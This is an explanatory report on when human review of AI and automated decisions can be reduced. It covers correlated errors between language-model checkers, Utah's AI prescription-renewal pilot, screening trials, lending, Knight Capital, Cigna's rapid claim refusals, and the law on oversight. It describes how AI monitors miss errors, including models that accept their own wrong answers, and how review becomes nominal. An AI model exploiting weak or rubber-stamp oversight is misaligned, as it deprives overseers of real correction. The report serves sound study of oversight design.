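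The checker is equally accurate in all three rows. The middle correlation is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between open models from different families in one test, where they read the models' judgments from their internal activity. Models from the same family had a correlation of 0.36. But choosing a checker from another family hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim, partly because differences in the models' accuracy mattered more. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% in this test and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% in another.

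A bank that upgrades both its agent and its automated checker to more accurate models may have fewer errors in total but catch a smaller share of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The mistakes of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

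Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the answer key, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

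Having a model check its own answers is the weakest arrangement. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six small open models review answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own as when it was another model's. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again did not fix this, because the model repeated the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

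Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested three leading models as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. That could still be more than chance, since two independent checkers that are each wrong on 15% of items would both be wrong on about 8% of the items that at least one got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much closer agreement between two kinds of automated judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of the other kind's confident errors.

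Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

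Giving the checker different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent and its checker can agree because both relied on the same outdated source, and that a checker is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use. The paper also recommends measuring how often the checker accepts the agent's actual errors, since high overall accuracy can hide missed errors. If an agent gets ten decisions in 1,000 wrong, a checker that approves everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the errors.

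## What happened where human checks were reduced

Some hospitals, lenders and brokers have already cut back human checks, and in a few cases the results have been measured. Utah has an unusually detailed plan for removing a human check in its prescription pilot, but according to the latest reports, physicians were still approving every renewal.

### Utah's plan

Under the Utah Department of Commerce agreement with Doctronic, physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients (Phase One), review them afterwards for the next 1,000 (Phase Two), and then check only a monthly sample.

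Medical Economics (2026) describes Phase One as the first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients across all drugs. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the per-class version would require at least 2,250 reviewed decisions. Under the actual terms, Phase One can end after an average of little more than one patient for each of the roughly 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in Phase Two, but the agreement requires review of every renewal.

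The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with its system, but sets no minimum rate. A later Utah agreement with Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, requires a rate above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and a second physician looked at the remaining 9%. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. These percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 requests:

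| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second found the renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Renew | Neither physician found the renewal appropriate yet | 2 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, so the people judging the system worked for the company that wants fewer reviews. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since started an independent review.

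According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, "agreement" meant only that the physician found the renewal appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. Physicians who did not agree wanted something more, such as a laboratory result. The 97% figure is based on an even more lenient measure, because only the renewals that the first physician questioned went to a second, who might also have questioned some that the first approved.

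In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. Some of the first physicians' objections, made to 9% of renewals, may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors. But the second physicians agreed with the first in about a third of the questioned cases. If they had objected to 9% of renewals regardless of the case, they would have agreed in only about one in eleven. Some of the questioned renewals were probably doubtful, unless knowing about the first objection made the second physicians more cautious.

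Checking whether the system and the physician agree cannot reveal an error caused by information that both lack. The system relies on the patient's answers and on Surescripts, which a May 2026 memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) describes as a fill record. A full health record might also show declining kidney function, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's blood pressure tablet last week, but the pharmacy record still lists it and the patient does not mention the change. If the system renews the tablet and the physician approves the renewal after reading the same file, the mistake counts as agreement.

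The memorandum defends the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill using the pharmacy's records. But the office concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It recommends encouraging patients to share their health record or speak to a clinician, without requiring either.

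One of its reasons is that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring laboratory results for four drugs on the list: three that prevent blood clots and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. According to the state's slides, one drug has since been removed from the list. These proposals suggest that outside critics found risks that the original screening missed.

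About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are mildly reassuring, but an unsuitable drug can take months to do harm, and a patient who becomes ill may not connect the illness with the renewal.

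### The medical board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. They said patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

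State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every refill. They also said that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and that Phase Two would begin only after the system had shown consistent safety in Phase One.

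This is a better answer to the request for an immediate halt than to the board's underlying objection. Physician review made the pilot safer in April, but the plan is to withdraw that review. There is no numerical pass mark, so the state will also have to decide what counts as consistent safety. It has since set up a joint working group with the board, which gives doctors more influence over that decision.

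In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But seven months after the January launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One. The published results therefore come from a system under full human review and cannot show what happens without it. The agreement, signed in October 2025, lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

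Utah is meanwhile starting similar experiments. In October, the state approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the state has brought in outside evaluators. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised the Doctronic pilot for having no plan for independent evaluation.

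### How much evidence it takes to remove a check

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because rare failures can fail to turn up in a small sample. If each case has a probability p of failing, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

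(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column below shows each bound applied to a system that handles 5,000 renewals a month.

| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every two months |

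Even if Phase One had no failures, the true failure rate could therefore be high enough to cause as many as 60 failures a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 cases without a failure, which is more than the first two phases provide if each patient counts as one case. If one case failed, it would need about 4,700. Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how serious an error is and how many errors the reviewer would have caught.

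Passing Legion's tests also leaves more uncertainty about the system's true disagreement rate than the pass marks suggest. The system could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. It could pass the second with nine in 1,000, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%. These are not injury rates, because many disagreements are harmless.

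The 3/n rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only a share d of them, n cases with no detected failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(n × d). At the 34% detection rate of the physicians who checked CORA's answers about skin disease, 250 such cases would give an upper bound of about 3.5%, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 would require nearly 9,000. A hospital should therefore measure its reviewers' detection rate with planted errors before it treats the absence of detected failures as evidence of safety.

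Renewals for repeat users add less evidence than renewals for new ones. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the system misses a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. A review of 500 renewals for 250 patients may therefore provide little more evidence than 250 independent cases.

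An upper bound on the rate of problems across all patients does not apply to each group of them. If 25 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and none has a problem, the upper bound for that group is about 11%. Doctronic hopes eventually to add drugs such as GLP-1s, used for diabetes and weight loss, and a clean record with blood pressure tablets would be very little evidence of safety with those drugs.

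Changing the system also weakens the evidence. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found 31% of the escalations overly cautious. This could spare patients an unnecessary appointment. But the tuned system would approve cases that the old one escalated, and the old approvals are no evidence of how well it handles those cases. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of a similar problem, in which vendors significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

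After a model update, the company could still use its evidence from the old version if it ran the new one on several thousand stored cases and had physicians review every case where the two decisions differed. If 40 of 3,000 decisions changed, the physicians would review 40 cases. This works less well for an agent that interviews patients, because the new version may ask questions that the stored cases don't answer.

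Utah could get stronger evidence by extending Phase Two. Once the system handled 5,000 renewals a month, full retrospective review would cover 3,000 cases in under three weeks, while a 10% sample would take six months to cover that many. Neither would reveal errors caused by information missing from the file, so to find those the state would have to check what happened to the patients afterward.

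### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden reduced the number of radiologists reading mammograms. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening supported by AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

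*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results on interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a clear screening.

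| | Double reading without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if it could be shown to raise the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The plausible range for the change in that rate ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the method passed narrowly.

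Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, of which 53 were invasive and 23 were still confined to where they began. But the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, and some might never have harmed the patient. Longer follow-up would help show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

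This is much stronger evidence than Utah's agreement rates because random assignment made the groups comparable, and an interval cancer counts against the method whether or not a radiologist recognised the original mistake. The result also qualifies the finding that British readers missed more cancers when the AI had missed them too. Even if readers rely too much on the AI in those cases, a programme can still find more cancers overall.

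A radiologist still read every examination in the MASAI trial. The trial supports removing the second reader from lower-risk cases, but it did not test removing the first. The AI both chose the number of readers and marked the images, so the trial also can't show how much each function contributed. The researchers used one AI system with experienced radiologists in Sweden, and a clinic with different equipment or less experienced staff might get worse results.

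### A diagnosis without a clinician

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the software IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

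Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested autonomous software for detecting diabetic retinopathy at ten primary care sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*). By the FDA's count, the software identified 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease, or 87%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, or 90%. About 4% of the patients it cleared had more than mild disease.

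An error rate of 4% is tolerable here because the disease usually progresses slowly, the patient is due for another test in a year, and a specialist examines everyone with a positive result. The same rate would be unacceptable for many other unchecked decisions. The FDA also limited the device to adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. Software that makes one narrow decision is much easier to test than an agent that must diagnose any condition a patient might have.

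Without an automated examination, patients often had none. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, while only 22% of those referred to a specialist did so within six months. A specialist might catch more disease per examination, but only in patients who come. Doctronic makes a similar argument about patients who go without medicine, though the Utah office said about three months into the pilot that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

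### Lending with and without human discretion

Automated underwriting, in which software decides who gets a loan and on what terms, has also done well without people in at least one large experiment. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied about 140,000 car loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or machine underwriting. The loans underwritten by machine earned 10.2% more profit each and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The machine's advantage was larger for complex loans and where the human underwriters' interests conflicted more with the lender's.

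The advantage on complex loans is surprising, because people who defend human checks usually want to keep them for complicated cases. A complicated application may contain more numbers than a person can weigh consistently, though a person may still do better when the decisive fact is missing from the file.

The experiment compared a machine with people who decided for themselves, so it does not show what happens when someone reviews the machine's decisions. Costello, Down and Mehta's field experiment came closer to testing that, and in it, discretion improved lending results. The two findings are compatible because the staff in the field experiment dealt with business customers they may have known, while a car lender may know little about an applicant beyond the form. A lender could test whether overrides help by allowing them on a random half of its applications and comparing the losses.

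Lenders also learn about their mistakes slowly and incompletely. A default may come years after the decision, and a lender usually doesn't learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Wrongful rejections can therefore increase unnoticed while the default rate falls. To detect them, a lender has to accept some additional losses by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would reject.

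### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, when its automatic trading system sent out millions of unintended orders. The system was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but it acted without human approval, and nobody could stop it quickly.

In its 2013 order against Knight, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened. Knight had updated the program that sent orders to the market, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function, unused since 2003, and the new program reused the setting that turned it on. When the market opened, the old function kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when a customer's order had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about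 45 minutes.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them promptly. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to the program sending the orders. Staff could see the positions growing but had no written procedure for such an emergency. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

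A person could not have approved each of Knight's trades in time. Knight needed an automatic limit to stop the orders, and someone with the authority and a rehearsed procedure to shut the system down. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so stopping after five minutes instead of 45 might have saved about $400 million. The error came from an incomplete update after years of successful trading, which shows that a system's safety record does not apply to a new version.

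### Why some checks were easier to remove

These cases are too few and too different to prove which conditions make it safe to remove a check, but they suggest that a narrow task is not enough. A narrow task helped with the eye device because researchers could test nearly everything the device had to do. Knight's program also had a narrow task, yet a single mistake could repeat millions of times. A system with a narrow task therefore needs a limit on total losses as well as on what it may do.

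Knight could see its positions growing within minutes, but its staff could not act fast enough to save the firm. Completed trades are also hard to reverse, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved. A useful fallback for a fast system takes effect automatically, such as blocking new orders when losses reach a set amount.

When errors take a long time to appear, patients need different protection. An interval cancer may take up to two years to appear, so a hospital that removed readers first and waited for complaints could miss many cancers before it noticed a problem. The Swedish researchers instead kept a comparison group and at least one reader for every woman. The eye device's repeat test also limits the harm, since it can catch a missed case before most patients lose much sight.

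Utah's plan has a narrow scope and a physician as backup. Its weakest point is feedback, because pharmacists and reviewing physicians may not learn that a patient's kidneys are failing until the patient is ill. Before ending advance approval, the state could randomly assign eligible patients to automated or physician-approved renewal and compare their hospital admissions, side effects and missed doses. The trial would need many thousands of patients because serious harm would probably be rare, but it would measure patients' health rather than whether two reviewers of the same file agree.

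## Reasons for human review that do not depend on accuracy

The argument for checking less is based on the premise that human checks exist to catch errors. If that were their only purpose, an agent that made no errors would need no checks.

Suppose a bank's agent has every relevant fact, applies the bank's rules correctly and estimates each applicant's chance of default exactly. It refuses a woman a loan because her chance of default is 12% and the bank's limit is 10%. An insurer's equally flawless agent refuses to pay for a cancer drug because the drug has a 5% chance of extending the patient's life by a year, and the insurer requires at least 10%. A reviewer who repeated the work would find nothing to correct. But the woman would probably have repaid the loan, and the patient might have lived longer. Both could reasonably ask who chose those limits and whether anyone will hear their objections.

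People give four other reasons for keeping a person involved: someone must answer for the outcome, the affected person should be able to contest it, some choices depend on the values of the patient or client, and institutions need staff who can take over.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

A program cannot pay damages, lose a licence or apologise. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of accidents involving automated systems, Elish (2019) accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice.

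Elish's main argument, however, is a serious objection to giving a reviewer that role. The person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

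In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The manufacturer's automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down just before the crash, but had no control over the design of the software or the brakes.

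The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses while the screen showed that the patient had received no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to detect the fault apart from patients' reports of pain.

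Even if an agent made no mistakes, someone would still have to answer for its decisions, because it carries out a policy that somebody chose. But this does not require a person to review each case. A clerk who signs every refusal but has no power over the bank's 10% limit only gives the applicant someone else to blame. The bank's directors can answer for the limit, and the company can pay compensation, as Doctronic must if its renewals harm a patient in Utah.

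### A chance to contest the decision

A person who contests a decision may supply a missing fact, dispute the rule or ask for an exception. The flawless agent already has all the facts, so the woman would have none to add. She could still argue that the limit is too strict or that her case deserves an exception, and someone with authority over the rule would have to decide.

Outside the thought experiment, appeals also help show whether an agent is as accurate as its owner believes. A patient can point out a fact missing from the file that both the agent and its reviewer use.

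However, few people appeal. The American health insurer Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal one large group of automated refusals, according to an internal document that the news organisation ProPublica obtained. Appeals are more common in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly serve people aged 65 or over. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a treatment in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica quotes. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure should not be applied to all refusals, but some patients who did not appeal probably had good cases too.

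People therefore still need a way to contest decisions when agents are more reliable, but this only requires a person whom they can reach on request and who can change the result. Where errors are common, review on request can't replace checking every case, because most people harmed by an error will never ask for a review.

### Choices that depend on values

In some decisions, the right choice depends on what the patient or client wants. One patient with advanced cancer may accept months of severe side effects for a small chance of another year, while another may prefer to be comfortable at home. Two investors of the same age and wealth may also differ in how much risk they will take for a higher return. Even an agent that calculates the odds perfectly cannot determine the right choice from the odds alone.

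Doctors often cite compassion as a reason to keep a doctor involved. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the president of the California Medical Association said that AI should never replace "the expertise and compassion of a trained physician".

Medical decisions should reflect the patient's values, which a doctor may misjudge or replace with their own. An agent could ask the patient directly and might have more time to listen. Current agents often fail at a task even when they know the user's preferences, as in VitaBench 2.0, but that is an accuracy problem that better agents could solve.

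Patients keep the right to choose, however accurate the agent is. A doctor can help a frightened patient work out what they want, but they need to talk before the decision, and a doctor who checks the agent's output afterwards may never have that conversation. The insurer's minimum for coverage is a different kind of choice, because it weighs one patient's chance of benefit against the cost to everyone who pays for the plan. Greater accuracy cannot settle that trade-off, so people have to set the limit and defend it.

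### People who can take over

Even a flawless agent can become unavailable. If the network fails or the supplier withdraws the model, a hospital will need staff who can prescribe safely without it.

Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a sudden handover can go. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors during a flight over the Atlantic, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, monitoring more than steering. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the wings lost lift. The stall warning went silent when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. The aircraft hit the ocean less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

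The accident supports the need for skilled people, but it is also evidence against relying on them as a last-minute backup. Elish cites research showing that pilots lose skills, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and that people perform worse in sudden handovers. Elish does not oppose the automation, which has made flying much safer overall.

Approving an agent's prescriptions would probably do little to preserve doctors' ability to write their own, which requires working through cases unaided. If the agent were flawless, practising on current patients would expose them to avoidable mistakes, so a hospital should use old or simulated cases. Hospitals would still need backup staff unless the service could never fail, but that need is a reason for training and rehearsals rather than for reviewing the agent's decisions.

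### What the law requires

None of these reasons requires a person to approve every decision of a flawless agent, but California law requires a clinician to make one kind of decision. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which took effect on January 1, 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse or change a requested treatment for reasons of medical necessity. AI may support the work but may not make the final decision to deny, delay or modify care, according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*. The professional must also consider each patient individually, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) notes.

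This duty applies however accurate the software is, because the law restricts who may refuse treatment. An insurer can automate more of its approvals, since the restriction covers only refusals and changes. This protects patients, who are harmed by wrong refusals, while the insurer pays most of the cost of a wrong approval. A state can still make exceptions to its own medical rules, as Utah did when it waived some of them for Doctronic.

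European data protection law covers more kinds of decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. TLT's *SCHUFA case* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. High accuracy does not exempt a decision. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

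In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this rule harder to avoid. A woman had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. It left the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring, Michalsons reports.

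Proven reliability does not relax the requirements of Article 22 of the GDPR and may make them apply to more cases. A bank has more reason to follow an accurate score, and the more closely it follows the score, the more likely the score is to count as the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many medical devices and those that assess people's creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and use. Good evidence of reliability could therefore justify monitoring a system instead of approving each decision, but it would not remove the duty to make human oversight possible.

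That duty does not yet apply. The EU postponed it through an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The start date for credit assessment moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. The start date for AI in products such as medical devices is now August 2, 2028, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*.

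American medical device law gives more weight to proven reliability, though indirectly. Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, which Hooper Lundy quotes, is that the software must let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on January 29, 2026, explains how the agency applies the exemption.

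The new guidance lets software give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, whereas the FDA previously expected a list. But the agency also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must act, according to the National Law Review. A doctor with only seconds to decide may not have time to review the basis of the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "time-critical" and that the guidance does not cover tools for patients.

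High accuracy does not meet the condition that a professional can review the basis of the advice. If software fails this condition, the FDA regulates it as a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, and the company can then submit evidence of its accuracy. Proven reliability can therefore replace a clinician's review of each case, as it did for the eye-screening software IDx-DR, provided that the FDA first reviews the evidence.

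American financial regulators leave more of the decision to companies. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of quantitative models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and sets no enforceable standards, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance therefore contains no requirement for human review that could be relaxed as agents become more reliable. Regulators will still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains. They said they would ask for information about banks' use of agents before deciding on further steps, and by June they were examining banks' AI more closely, according to The Daily Record (2026).

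Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes FINRA, the brokers' regulator, as saying that brokers must follow the same rules when they use generative AI as when they use any other tool. For agents, FINRA's *GenAI* suggests only that companies consider where to have human-in-the-loop oversight. A broker that uses generative AI to supervise its business may take the model's reliability and accuracy into account, according to DLA Piper (2025), but FINRA appears to expect some human oversight, adapted quality testing, or both. In January 2026, FINRA also warned that agents lack human judgment and tacit knowledge, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026).

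### When review is only nominal

A company can obey a rule that requires human review without giving the reviewer any influence over the result. Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the decision. A low override rate alone does not prove that review is nominal, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate agent would also approve nearly every decision. The time reviewers spend and the share of planted errors they catch are better evidence.

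In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna would cover the test or procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees said that doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

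At that average, doctors would spend about 100 hours on 300,000 refusals. Five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, a year's work for about 12 full-time doctors.

The reported costs explain why an insurer might want a signature without a review. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review would probably have cost more than that, so if one had been required, most of these refusals would not have been worth making. The requirement would have protected patients even if the doctors had never found a mistake.

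The Cigna Group disputes this account in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. It says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it processes. According to Cigna, the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and the treating doctor can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim. Cigna also says that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal, and that the savings go to its clients. It describes PxDx as simple code-matching, with no algorithm or AI, and says that its medical directors do review claims whose codes do not match.

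Some of these points suggest less harm, but the company's statement contains no alternative to the 1.2-second figure. Whether PxDx counts as AI also matters little here, because a doctor could sign an agent's refusals just as quickly.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, March 2025) allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge ruled that an algorithm's decision does not meet that promise merely because "a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

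At that stage the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also found that three of the six named patients could not challenge PxDx, because the evidence showed PxDx had not processed their claims. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their court filing, *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

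### Whether to keep a responsible professional

Nominal review can be worse than none if it persuades people that a bad system is safe. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 such policies. Green concludes that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm or deciding not to use it. Four years later, Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and little time (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

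Green proposes scrutinizing the system before anyone uses it. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, then obtain public approval. This would help prevent the adoption of systems that nobody should use, but a patient who receives a wrong refusal from an approved system would still need someone to correct it.

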